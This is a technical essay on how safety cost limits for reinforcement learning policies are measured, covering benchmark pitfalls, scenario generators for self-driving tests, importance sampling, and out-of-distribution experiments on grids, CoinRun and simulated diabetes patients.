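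Removing outliers from cost data can remove the episodes that matter most for safety. OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the costs of training episodes over five seeds but omits points more than three standard deviations from the mean. If 99 episodes each cost 10 and one costs 1,000, the average is 19.9, but this filter drops the last episode and lowers the average to 10.

Results can also mislead when a rule ends the episode once cost reaches the limit. OmniSafe includes two algorithms with such a rule, and on several tasks their cost is exactly 25.00 ± 0.00. Ji and colleagues explain that the stopping rule causes this. It would produce the same figure on any floor, however crowded, where the policy kept entering hazards. The figure is useful only if the deployed robot also has a monitor that counts cost and can stop safely.

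### Navigation tasks and velocity tasks

Safety-Gymnasium's tasks fall into two groups that test very different things. In navigation tasks, a robot reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes a box or circles within boundaries. Hazards and other objects generally appear in new places each episode. In velocity tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid runs or swims, and each step above a set speed costs 1:

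$$C(s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(s, a) > v_{\text{limit}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The robot's body, the physics and the speed limit are the same in every episode, and only the starting pose and motion vary slightly. Testing a policy on these episodes therefore shows whether its expected cost is within the limit, $J_C(\pi, z_0) \le d$, in one environment $z_0$. More episodes would measure that cost more precisely, but testing another environment would require changing something like the robot's mass or the friction of the ground.

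Circle2D, a small task that Eckel and colleagues designed for quick experiments, is also close to a single environment. The agent starts at varying points in a rectangle and moves towards a target inside a forbidden region, whose shape is fixed at each difficulty level.

Ji and colleagues write that all their constrained algorithms met the cost limit on the velocity tasks, whereas performance fluctuated strongly on the more random navigation tasks. In their table, however, 4 of the 48 pairings of a constrained algorithm with a velocity task have an average cost above the limit, including one at 2.38 times the limit. Of the 160 pairings with a navigation task, 87 are above the limit, including 32 at more than twice the limit.

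Noise explains part of this difference. If an algorithm steers cost towards 25 and a tester measures it over a few episodes, around half of the measurements will be above 25. But noise doesn't plausibly explain costs of two to five times the limit. The comparison doesn't prove that changing layouts are the cause either, because the tasks differ in other ways. A runner controls its own speed directly, whereas a navigating robot has to detect hazards and find a route around them. A cleaner experiment would train the same robot on the same navigation task twice, once with a fixed layout and once with new layouts.

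These navigation failures occurred on the distribution of layouts that the policies trained on, so they aren't failures to generalise.

Velocity tasks show the effect of the training seed more clearly because the environment barely varies. OmniSafe lists a cost of 59.6 ± 117.4 for TRPO-Lagrangian, another version of the Lagrangian method, on the humanoid task. Four training runs with a cost of about 1 and a fifth with a cost of about 294 would produce these figures. If so, the average is not close to the cost of any of the five policies. Anyone deploying one of them needs to know that policy's cost, so a certificate has to name a single frozen policy rather than an algorithm.

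### Endless layouts and numbered levels

Ray and colleagues randomised Safety Gym's layouts because they worried that agents in older benchmarks could succeed by memorising particular paths. Their simpler robots trained for 10,000 episodes and saw about 10,000 layouts, each only once, so memorising a layout would not have helped them.

As a result, each new training batch consists of layouts that the policy has never seen. The cost measured during training is already a cost on new layouts, so testing the finished policy on more layouts from the same generator mainly makes the estimate more precise. The generalisation gap should be close to zero, apart from the effects of exploration noise and any selection between policies. Such a result shows that the policy can handle the generator's distribution.

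Safety Gym can't show what would happen if training used only a few environments, because no policy in it trains repeatedly on a finite set of layouts. Suppose a company scans 20 buildings and trains a cleaning robot in simulations of them, returning to each building thousands of times. The policy could learn where the hazards are in those 20 buildings instead of learning to avoid hazards in general. Its cost might then be 15 in the training buildings and 60 in a new one.

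Randomised layouts also test a policy only within the generator's settings. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, obstacle positions change between episodes, but the number and types of obstacles stay constant. A policy could meet the cost limit on many of these layouts and still exceed it on a floor with twice as many obstacles. Ray and colleagues suggested training an agent on the easier version of a Safety Gym task and then moving it to the version with more hazards. They were interested in how quickly the agent would adapt, but the same pair of tasks could test a frozen policy.

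Researchers working with video games already had a way to measure memorisation. CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2018, generates each level from a number. Researchers train an agent on a fixed set of levels, then test it on levels outside that set. They repeat this with larger training sets to find how many levels an agent needs before it scores as well on new levels as in training. CoinRun agents needed many thousands. Procgen, a later suite from OpenAI, extended the approach to 16 games. Its recommended protocol trains agents on 200 levels at the easy setting or 500 at the hard setting and tests them on the generator's full range, which is so large that nearly every test level is new.

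CoinRun and Procgen measure reward and have no cost limit. Ray and colleagues knew of CoinRun's split between training and test levels but did not adopt one, although they note that their tools would support it. A researcher could easily apply the same idea to cost by training policies on 10, 100 and 1,000 fixed layouts, each with a cost limit of 25, and testing them all on the same 500 new layouts. If cost on the new layouts fell towards 25 as the number of training layouts grew, the researcher would learn how many training layouts are needed for the limit to hold on new ones.

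*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a safety benchmark with held-out test levels. An agent moves around a grid where patterns of living cells grow and die according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. It earns reward for building some patterns and removing others, and it may destroy unrelated patterns along the way. The benchmark has 100 fixed test levels for each type of task. The training levels come from the same kind of procedure, so researchers can train on similar levels without using the test levels.

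SafeLife also withholds its safety measure from the agent during training. After an episode, the program compares the final patterns with those that would have developed if the agent had done nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that an agent trained on this score would overfit to the test criteria and would not learn to avoid side effects in general. In constrained reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent trains on the same cost function that the tester later applies, so the tests cover only the hazards that the designer listed.

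### What makes environments held out

Starting training and testing from different seeds doesn't always ensure that the test layouts are new. Suppose a generator adds 1 to its seed at the start of each episode. A training run that starts from seed 0 and lasts 10,000 episodes uses seeds 0 to 9,999, so a test that starts from seed 5 would repeat layouts from training. OmniSafe's sample script uses the seeds 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. With a generator like this, five training runs starting from those seeds would share almost all their layouts. A safer method is to reserve a range of seeds for testing that training can never reach, such as all seeds above one million, and to check that the resulting layouts differ from those used in training.

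Everything that affects the policy's actions must also stay frozen during the test, including any running averages used to rescale sensor readings. If those averages keep updating on test floors, the policy is adapting to those floors.

Finally, the test costs must not influence any decision about the policy. A floor that never appears in training can still affect the result if researchers use it to choose the learning rate, the form of the constraint or when to stop training, because each choice favours policies that happened to do well on that floor.

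Gronauer's results involve this kind of selection. For each constrained algorithm and task, he tried nine combinations of settings and averaged each one's scores over four training runs. He then reported the combination with the highest reward among those that met the limit, or the one with the smallest violation if none did. The search was reasonable, because no single combination worked well on every task and comparing algorithms at their default settings could have been misleading. But the results table reports the same cost scores that he used to choose the combinations. Of its 64 average costs for constrained algorithms, 28 lie between 90% and 100% of the limit. With margins that small, even a slight selection bias could turn a violation into a pass.

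The same problem affects public test sets over time. If many teams publish results on SafeLife's 100 levels for one type of task and keep the methods that score well, the levels gradually become part of development, even if no agent trains on them.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its test cost

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Cost often oscillates around the limit, so researchers have reason to look for a good checkpoint instead of taking the last one. OmniSafe's sample evaluation script loads every saved checkpoint and runs it for one episode. This is convenient for inspecting the policies but would be a poor way to choose between them.

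A worked example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose training saves 10 checkpoints that are all equally unsafe. In each episode, a policy has a 70% chance of avoiding the hazards, for a cost of 0, and a 30% chance of getting stuck in one, for a cost of 90. The true expected cost of every checkpoint is

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 90 = 27,$$

which is above the limit of 25. A researcher tests each checkpoint in 10 separate episodes. If $K$ of the 10 episodes go wrong, the measured cost is $9K$, so a checkpoint appears to meet the limit when $K$ is 0, 1 or 2. For a single checkpoint, the probability of this is about 38%.

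The researcher then picks the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost. The chance that at least one of the 10 appears to meet the limit is

$$1 - (1 - 0.383)^{10} \approx 99\%,$$

and the lowest measured cost averages about 8.6. If the researcher reports the same 10 episodes that decided the choice, a policy with a true cost of 27 appears to use about a third of its allowance. In new episodes, its average returns to 27. Nothing about the policy or the environments has changed, so anyone who took the increase for a generalisation gap would be mistaken.

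Running more episodes shrinks the bias but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 episodes per checkpoint, the lowest of the 10 measured costs would still average about 25, right at the limit. Running all checkpoints on the same floors makes comparing them fairer, but if those floors happen to be easy, every measured cost will be too low.

The remedy is to use three sets of environments. The researcher trains policies in the first set, compares settings and checkpoints in the second, and runs the chosen policy in a test set that has not influenced any decision. The researcher then reports the policy's cost in the test set, whether or not it exceeds the limit. If the cost is too high and the researcher tries another checkpoint, the old test set becomes part of the selection set, and the next policy needs a new test set.

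## Scenario generators and what their failure rates measure

A test set that played no part in training can still be a poor match for the places where a robot or car will work. Its environments come from a scenario generator, a program that produces test environments from rules, recorded data or a search for failures. In this section, $p(z)$ is the probability of meeting environment $z$ in deployment, and $q(z)$ is the probability that the generator produces it. A tester who runs a frozen policy in many generated environments and averages the cost is estimating

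$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\bigl[J_C(\pi, z)\bigr],$$

but the designer wants the average under $p$. For rare events, the two can differ by a factor of thousands. Most research on this problem concerns self-driving cars, where the usual unsafe event is a collision.

### Roads assembled from rules

MetaDrive is a driving simulator that builds road maps out of standard pieces, such as straights, curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, describe the procedure:

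1. The program picks a type of piece at random, along with random values for properties such as its length, curvature and number of lanes.
2. It rotates the piece so that one of its open ends joins an open end of the existing road.
3. If the new piece crosses the existing road, the program discards it and tries another. After a set number of failed attempts, it also removes the previous piece.
4. Once the map has enough pieces, the program adds traffic, with random vehicle types, target speeds and destinations.

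For safety tasks, the program also scatters obstacles such as traffic cones and broken-down vehicles, and each crash costs 1.

The average cost over such maps depends on the program's own rules, which nobody set by counting real roads. Even the share of roundabouts is hard to predict, because large pieces probably fail the crossing check more often than small ones. The same applies to the physics. The simulator's documentation, MetaDrive's *Environments*, gives an example that draws wheel friction from between 0.1 and 2.5, and notes that values above 1.2 make little difference to performance. If the draws are uniform, more than half of the test cars have friction above 1.2. A policy that fails on slippery roads could then have a low average cost in testing but a high one in a cold climate.

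### MetaDrive's experiment on the number of training scenes

With MetaDrive, unlike Safety Gym, researchers can train a policy on a fixed set of numbered scenes and test it on others, as they do with CoinRun's levels. In *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) used PGDrive, MetaDrive's predecessor, to measure how the number of training scenes affects driving in new ones. They trained separate policies on seven sets of between 1 and 1,000 scenes, tested them all on the same held-out scenes, and repeated every experiment five times. Policies trained on a single scene did far worse in the test scenes than in training, and the difference shrank as the number of training scenes grew.

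Li and colleagues then added obstacles and a cost limit of 3 crashes per episode, and again varied the number of training scenes. They compared the Lagrangian method with a fixed penalty for each crash, using PPO for both. With few training scenes, both methods had a low cost in training and a high cost in the test scenes. Adding training scenes lowered the test cost. The Lagrangian method's test cost was about half that of the fixed penalty, but it too overfitted to its training scenes. They plot these costs without tabulating them, so the experiment shows a clear trend but not the exact number of scenes at which the limit starts to hold.

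The MetaDrive paper includes a table of test costs for a related benchmark, in which each policy trained for 500,000 steps. SAC is another standard algorithm. The last column shows the share of episodes in which the car reached its destination.

| Method | Mean test cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed penalty | 3.38 | 80% |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 3.33 | 21% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1.90 | 71% |
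| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.82 | 48% |
| CPO | 1.71 | 21% |

The paper lists a cost limit of 1 for the three constrained algorithms. If that limit applied here, all three exceeded it by at least 70% in the test scenes. Li and colleagues describe SAC-Lagrangian as satisfying its constraint during training, so its test cost of 1.90 would suggest a generalisation gap. They give no number for its final training cost, so the size of any gap is unknown.

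All of these test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes. The experiments show that a cost limit can fail even when only the generator's random seeds change.

### Scenes from recorded traffic

Test scenes can come from recordings of real traffic instead of being invented. ScenarioNet, released in 2023, converts recordings from several datasets into one format that MetaDrive can load. Waymax, a simulator that the self-driving company Waymo released the same year, runs scenes from the company's own data. In the simplest kind of replay, the simulator rebuilds the recorded road, the tested policy controls one car, called the ego vehicle, and every other vehicle follows its recorded path.

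This creates a problem when the policy departs from what the original driver did. MetaDrive's documentation shows a policy stopping where the original driver kept going, so the car behind, still following its recorded path, drives into it. A real driver would probably have braked. The simulator can instead control the other cars with simple driver models that react to the ego vehicle, but then the cost depends on how closely those models match human driving.

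The average cost over recorded scenes estimates the average for the times and places where the recording cars drove. Many of those scenes are uneventful. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the ego vehicle never moves in 20.44% of clips, and no other road user is within 10 metres in 30.39% of opening frames. Suppose a policy has an average cost of 30 in scenes where the car moves and a cost of 0 in the 20% where it waits. Its overall average is 24, which meets a limit of 25. Whether this result is fair depends on whether the deployed car will wait as often.

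Recorded scenes may also be unusually safe. Li and colleagues tested their policies on scenes from another dataset, Argoverse, and were surprised by how well the policies did. They suggest the recorded scenes were easier than MetaDrive's, partly because people who collect driving data drive cautiously.

Crash records have the opposite bias. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes them as a primary source of real dangerous situations. If a policy crashes in 10% of scenes rebuilt from such records, that rate estimates its chance of crashing in situations where human drivers crashed. The rate doesn't cover situations that people handle easily but the policy doesn't.

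A tester can also alter a recording, such as by starting one car closer or making it drive faster. This produces more varied scenes, but the tester can no longer tell directly from the data how often an altered scene occurs.

### Grids of parameters

A tester can choose several values for each parameter and test every combination. Li and colleagues did this with one parameter, traffic density. They trained two policies on the same 100 maps, one at a fixed density of 0.1 and the other at densities between 0 and 0.4. They tested both on new maps at seven densities from 0 to 0.6. In the simulator, a density of 0.1 means about 8 other vehicles per scene and 0.5 means about 43. The policy trained at a fixed density failed completely in dense traffic, while the other still drove relatively well at 0.5 and 0.6, which were outside its training range.

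Each point on a grid gives the expected cost in one kind of environment. A plain average gives every point the same weight, which rarely matches deployment. Suppose a policy's costs at the seven traffic densities are 2, 4, 7, 12, 20, 35 and 60. The plain average is 20, which is within a limit of 25. In a city where only the three highest densities occur, equally often, the average would be about 38. In a rural area where only the three lowest occur, equally often, it would be about 4. The separate results are more useful than their average because anyone who knows the local traffic can weight them to match it.

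Each parameter added to a grid multiplies the number of test runs. MetaDrive can vary a car's engine force, braking force, friction, steering range and mass, and ten values for each would give 100,000 combinations. A grid also leaves gaps between its points. If a car takes a curve safely at one friction value and slides off at the next, the grid doesn't show where in between it begins to fail. Some researchers fill such gaps with proofs or confidence bounds.

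Grids work well for showing which conditions a tester has covered. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* cites work that treats coverage of the "operational design domain", the conditions a car is designed to drive in, as a main part of the argument that the car is safe. Coverage shows that someone tested the car in heavy rain, for example, but not how often the car will encounter it.

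### Searching for failures

Many generators search for serious failures deliberately, because these may be so rare that random scenes almost never contain one. Adaptive stress testing, which Stanford researchers and colleagues introduced in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, is an early example. The tester freezes the policy and trains a second agent to control disturbances, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. The agent gets reward for causing a failure, and more if the disturbances were likely, so the failures it finds are plausible. SafeBench, from 2022, put several methods of generating dangerous scenes in one driving simulator so that researchers could compare how different driving policies perform.

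In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car and earned 20 points for each crash. In one crash, a car cut in from the front right, another changed lanes from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right, boxing in the tested car. Each manoeuvre is ordinary, but real drivers would very rarely make all three at once.

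*ScenePilot* (2026) criticises methods that aim only to make the car crash, because some of the resulting failures are uninformative or physically impossible. Other recent generators try to keep their scenes realistic:

- *SaFeR* (2026) starts from a model of natural driving and lets the dangerous vehicle choose only among moves that the model considers likely.
- Wu and colleagues search over how a scene begins. They train a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by gradually removing noise, on recorded scenes. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust how it places the dangerous vehicle, rewarding scenes that become critical when the tested policy drives.
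- *RiskFlow* (2026) generates scenes in a single step, because the many steps of a diffusion model are slow and let errors accumulate.

When a test searches for scenes that make a policy crash, the share of crashes estimates how often the policy crashes in the scenes the search selected. A better search increases this share even if the policy stays the same. If the search adapts to each policy separately, a lower share for one policy may only mean that the search worked less well on it. Even if the search is restricted to plausible behaviour, the share doesn't estimate the crash rate in deployment, because plausible scenes can still be very rare.

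Failure search is most useful for disproving claims. If a designer claims that a policy's mean cost is within the limit in every environment of a set, one environment in that set where the cost averages above the limit over repeated episodes refutes the claim. A search that finds no such environment is much weaker evidence for the claim, because a better search might have found one.

### Importance sampling

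If the tester knows both $p$ and $q$, a standard technique called importance sampling can turn costs under the generator into an estimate for deployment. The derivation multiplies and divides by $q(z)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\bigl[J_C(\pi, z)\bigr] = \sum_z p(z)\, J_C(\pi, z) = \sum_z q(z)\, \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\, J_C(\pi, z) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\, J_C(\pi, z)\right].$$

So the tester multiplies each episode cost $G_i$ by the weight $p(z_i)/q(z_i)$ and takes the average over $n$ tests:

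$$\hat{J}_C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}\, G_i.$$

A scene that the generator produces 1,000 times as often as it occurs in deployment gets a weight of 1/1,000. Feng and colleagues note that the estimate is right on average only if $q(z)$ is above zero wherever a failure can occur in deployment.

Suppose a lorry sheds its load just ahead in 1 in 10,000 trips, but a scenario generator includes this event in half of its scenes. A policy crashes in 40% of the scenes with the event and never otherwise.

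| | With the event | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in deployment, $p$ | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Probability in the generator, $q$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight, $p/q$ | 0.0002 | 1.9998 |
| Chance of a crash | 40% | 0% |

In 1,000 generated scenes, about 500 contain the event and about 200 end in a crash, for a raw crash rate of 20%. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{200 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.00004,$$

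or 1 crash in 25,000 trips, which equals the true rate of $0.0001 \times 0.4$. The raw rate is 5,000 times too high. The standard error of the corrected estimate is about 6% of its value. To be as precise with scenes drawn directly from deployment, the tester would need about 6.25 million of them.

The correction can also change whether a policy appears to meet a cost limit. Suppose instead that the policy's mean cost is 900 with the event and 20 without it. The generator's raw average is then 460, above a limit of 25, but the average in deployment is 20.09, which is below the limit.

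### When the deployment probabilities are wrong

The tester has only an estimate of $p$, and any error in it changes the corrected crash rate by the same factor. If the lorry event occurs in 1 in 1,000 trips, the true crash rate is 0.0004, but the corrected estimate is still 0.00004, ten times too low. More tests would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. Whether the policy meets a cost limit can be less sensitive to errors in $p$. In the example with costs of 900 and 20, the average stays below 25 until the event occurs in more than about 1 in 176 trips, so the assumed 1 in 10,000 could be more than 50 times too low without changing the conclusion.

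If an event occurs on 1 in 10,000 trips, estimating its probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million recorded trips, enough to observe the event about 100 times. Importance sampling therefore still requires large amounts of real driving data, but testers can reuse the same recordings for every later policy.

Errors can also compound over time. In a driving simulator, the probability of a scene is the product of the probabilities of the other drivers' moves. If a traffic model makes each of 20 moves in a crash sequence 10% too likely, the whole sequence becomes 6.7 times as likely as it should be ($1.1^{20}$).

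A poor choice of $q$ causes a different problem, even if $p$ is exactly right. Suppose the policy also fails in another situation, which occurs in 1 in 1,000 trips but in only 1 in 100,000 generated scenes. A test of 1,000 scenes would miss it 99% of the time, and the estimate would be too low without any warning. One precaution, described in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), is to build the generator as a mixture that covers each separate region of dangerous scenes. Another established method adapts the generator step by step towards failures, and *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends it to situations that involve a sequence of decisions.

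### Reweighted crash rates on a simulated highway

Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to driving on a large scale. For $p$, they used a traffic model built from recordings of human drivers from two programmes at the University of Michigan. The model assigns probabilities to the possible moves of each surrounding vehicle. Every tenth of a second, a vehicle can change lanes to the left or right or choose one of 31 levels of acceleration.

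For $q$, they trained a neural network to choose the probability that a selected vehicle acts dangerously at selected moments. At all other times, the traffic follows the natural model. The network is rewarded for making estimates of the crash rate more precise. Because almost all driving is uneventful, they trained it only on moments when a crash could soon happen. Mcity, the university's test facility, gives the example of another driver running a red light.

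In the basic experiment, Feng and colleagues tested a simulated self-driving car over 400 metres of two-lane highway. They ran about 234 million episodes in natural traffic and 3.15 million with the generator.

| | Natural traffic | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crash rate per episode | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Tests needed for a 30% margin of error | 190 million | 91,000 |

The raw crash rate under the generator was about 20,000 times the natural rate. After weighting, the two crash rate estimates agreed within their margins of error, and the generator needed about 2,100 times fewer tests. The comparison is less precise than the number of episodes suggests, because 234 million episodes at the natural rate include only about 37 crashes. On a three-lane highway over 25 kilometres, the generator needed 1,800 tests instead of 1.7 million.

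At an earlier stage of their work, Feng and colleagues trained the network only on scenes it had generated itself. Its raw crash rate rose during training, but the weighted estimate came out too low. They explain that such a network can miss failures because it can stop generating a manoeuvre that leads to crashes, and its training data then contains nothing to correct the omission. They solved this by training it on data from a fixed mixture, with dangerous manoeuvres 1% of the time and natural behaviour otherwise.

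The agreement between the two columns shows that the weighting works inside the simulator, but not that the traffic model matches real roads. Feng and colleagues argue that the model can represent real-world safety because it comes entirely from recorded driving, but a model can fit everyday driving well and still be wrong about the rare combinations of moves that cause crashes.

They also tested a real car on two test tracks, surrounding it with virtual vehicles that its sensors and software treated as real traffic. They estimated the crash rate with a 30% margin of error after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in natural traffic. They used a simplified traffic model for these tests because the detailed one would still have required about 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group. The track results therefore show that the method is faster,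 but the crash rates are not estimates of those on public roads.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) continues this line of work and still estimates the crash rate under natural traffic. Results from newer generators are harder to reweight. A diffusion model can produce a realistic scene without giving the exact probability $q(z)$ of producing it, which the tester needs to compute the weight.

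### Environments that a generator cannot produce

No weighting can correct for environments with $q(z) = 0$, because they never appear in a test. In 2021, MetaDrive had neither pedestrians nor traffic lights, so no policy tested in it could hit a pedestrian. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that sorts the features of a driving scene into six layers, but their generator varies only two of them, the shape of the road and the moving vehicles, and leaves out others such as weather.

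The damage depends on how much of deployment is missing and how high the cost can be there. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, and a policy averages 20 in the environments that the generator covers. If those make up 99% of deployment, the overall average could be as high as

$$0.99 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 29.8,$$

which breaks a limit of 25. To be sure of meeting the limit without knowing anything about the missing environments, the designer would need them to make up no more than about 0.5% of deployment.

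Supporters of failure search and recorded data can reply that these methods considerably widen the range of scenarios. A search can reach the three-car trap that Feng and colleagues found, which random sampling might not produce in years of simulated driving. Wu and colleagues go beyond recorded starting positions, which they think limit the failures a search can find. Recorded data also contains situations that no programmer thought to include.

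A search can widen the range of scenes that get tested, but it can vary only what the simulator represents. If the simulator has no ice, no search will find a crash on ice. Recordings can add new kinds of situation, but only those that occurred while someone was recording, and often only in simplified form. For example, a conversion that keeps only lanes, vehicles and people will drop a mattress lying on the road. A tester can estimate how much is missing by making new recordings in the intended area and counting the scenes that the generator could not have produced.

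## Experiments that test constrained policies outside their training environments

The most direct test of a learned cost limit is to freeze a policy and compare its safety in its training environments with its safety in other environments. Besides Li and colleagues' driving experiments, researchers have tried this with small grids, simulated diabetes patients and robots with altered physics. The definition of unsafe behavior varies across these experiments, and not all the policies had a cost limit.

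### Lava grids and CoinRun

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an agent that has met a danger in training will avoid the same danger in a new place. The first environments were 5-by-5 grids with one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping on lava, and either event ended the episode. Otherwise, the episode ended after 50 steps with no reward. In a harder version, the agent at first saw only part of the map and uncovered the rest as it moved.

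These agents had no cost limit, and lava only reduced their reward. But Kenton and colleagues counted catastrophes (episodes that ended in lava) separately from timeouts, which they considered acceptable, and they drew the training and test grids from the same distribution. The share of test grids where the episode ended in lava is therefore a violation rate across environments for a cost limit of zero.

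Every agent trained until it stopped improving on its training grids. After training on 1,000 grids, a standard agent still walked into lava on some new ones. The paper cites earlier work on similar grids in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000, so the failures probably came from too few training grids.

Two changes reduced catastrophes considerably, even with very few training grids. One was to train nine networks independently and average their estimates of how good each action is. If one network wrongly rates a step into lava as the best move, the other eight usually outweigh it. The other change was to add a blocking classifier, a separate network trained on the agent's history to predict which actions end in lava. At test time, the program blocks any action the classifier rates as too dangerous and tries the agent's next choice. With more than 100 training grids,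 an agent with the classifier solved fewer new grids than one without it, possibly because the classifier also blocked harmless moves.

Kenton and colleagues simplified the platform game CoinRun so that lava was the only danger, then trained five agents on each of four sets of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five agents' decisions barely changed the share of new levels that ended in catastrophe. They suspect that timing explains why this helped more on the grid, where the agent lands in lava one step after its mistake. In CoinRun, the agent jumps, can't change course in mid-air, and lands in lava several steps later.

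They then tested whether the agents' disagreement could be used to warn a human to step in. For agents trained on 10 levels and tested on 1,000 new ones, adding the spread of the five agents' value estimates to their average improved predictions of a fall one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on 25 levels. A one-step warning is of little use if the agent is already in the air.

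### One training patient and nine new ones

Kwon and colleagues ran a diabetes experiment with a cost limit. Every five minutes, an agent recommends an insulin dose and a meal size to a simulated patient. The simulator has nine cohorts of ten patients, one for each combination of age group (children, adolescents or adults) and condition (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump or type 2 without one). For each cohort, they trained policies on patient 1 alone, using eight constrained algorithms and three training seeds, and tested them on patients 2 to 10. Each training run lasted 5 million steps, or about 47 years of treatment for one patient.

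They judged the policies by two clinical measures. Time in range is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is the average over time of

$$r(G) = 10\,\bigl[1.509\,\bigl((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\bigr)\bigr]^2,$$

where $G$ is the glucose level. This is zero at about 112 mg/dL, about 7.7 at either end of the target range, and 18 at 54 mg/dL, the threshold for severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose).

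| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
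| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of the safety requirements. Seven of the eight algorithms met both on average for the training patients, but none did for the unseen patients. With PPO-Lagrangian, time outside the target range rose from about 3.5 hours a day for the training patients to 6 for the unseen ones. PCPO had only a small gap between the two groups because it already did badly on the training patients.

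The paper reports that time in range fell by more than 10%. For RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which lost 8.9 and 8.4 percentage points, this is true only of the relative fall. The size of the gap is also uncertain because more detailed results in the paper's appendix give different figures. They put PPO-Lagrangian's time in range on unseen patients at 78.7%, 80.1% and 77.6% for the three types of diabetes. These average 78.8%, not 75.2%, which would shrink the gap from 10.1 points to 6.5. The paper doesn't explain the difference. By the appendix figures, the seven competent algorithms still lost between 5 and 12 points each.

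### Whether the glucose results show a broken cost limit

The policies trained against a cost, not against time in range. The cost limit was 100 per one-day episode. By the formula in the paper's appendix, a steady glucose level of $G$ between 54 and 70 mg/dL costs

$$0.35 \times 3 \times \frac{70 - G}{20}$$

per five-minute step. A patient who stayed at 60 mg/dL would cost 0.525 per step and could remain there for almost 16 hours a day within the limit. That patient would be in range only a third of the time. A policy can therefore fail the clinical requirements badly and still meet its cost limit.

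Kwon and colleagues report that episode cost and the risk index are correlated across policies, so the cost probably rose on unseen patients too. They don't tabulate the cost for those patients, so it's unclear whether it exceeded 100. The experiment is strong evidence that clinical safety learned on one patient can fail on others, but weaker evidence that the policies exceeded the cost limit they were trained under.

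Kwon and colleagues trained on one-day episodes and tested on seven-day ones. According to their appendix, the results on training patients also come from seven-day episodes, so episode length can't explain the difference between those results and the results on held-out patients. The longer episodes may have made both sets of results worse.

A more serious worry is that patient 1 may be easier to treat than the other nine. If so, even a policy trained on all ten patients would do worse on those nine, and part of the gap would reflect harder patients instead of poor generalisation. The eight algorithms' agreement doesn't rule this out, because they all trained on the same patients. Training a separate policy on each of the other patients would show how well each can be treated. Training on patient 5 and testing on patient 1 would be a quicker check.

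Kwon and colleagues also trained on only one patient, because data on real patients are scarce. Their results don't show how a policy trained on hundreds of patients would perform. Policies trained in MetaDrive improved as the number of training scenes grew, and treatment policies may also improve with more patients.

Too much insulin seems to have been a bigger problem than too little. Under PPO-Lagrangian, unseen patients with type 1 diabetes had a hypoglycaemia rate of 13.3% and a hyperglycaemia rate of 2.0%. The hypoglycaemia occurred even though the simulator blocks insulin when measured glucose is below 70 mg/dL. Insulin acts slowly, so a dose given when glucose is at a safe level can make it fall too low an hour or two later.

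### A shield for insulin doses

To close the gap without retraining, Kwon and colleagues added a shield. It relies on a neural network that predicts a patient's glucose over the next two hours, and works as follows:

1. The network combines a set of learned glucose patterns, choosing weights that best fit the patient's own recent data.
2. The shield takes the policy's most probable insulin doses and pairs each with every possible meal size.
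3. It predicts the glucose curve for each pair and marks the pair as unsafe if the curve drops below 80 mg/dL or rises above a threshold somewhat under 180.
4. It subtracts a penalty from the log-probability of each unsafe pair. A penalty of 5 divides the odds of choosing it by about 150, so the policy can still choose it occasionally.

If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield recommends carbohydrates and blocks insulin. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it does not change the policy's actions, because small errors in that range would otherwise trigger repeated, unnecessary corrections.

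The table gives time in range on unseen patients for two of the algorithms.

| Patients | PPO-Lagrangian alone | With shield | CPO alone | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 77.5% | 85.6% | 80.8% | 85.5% |
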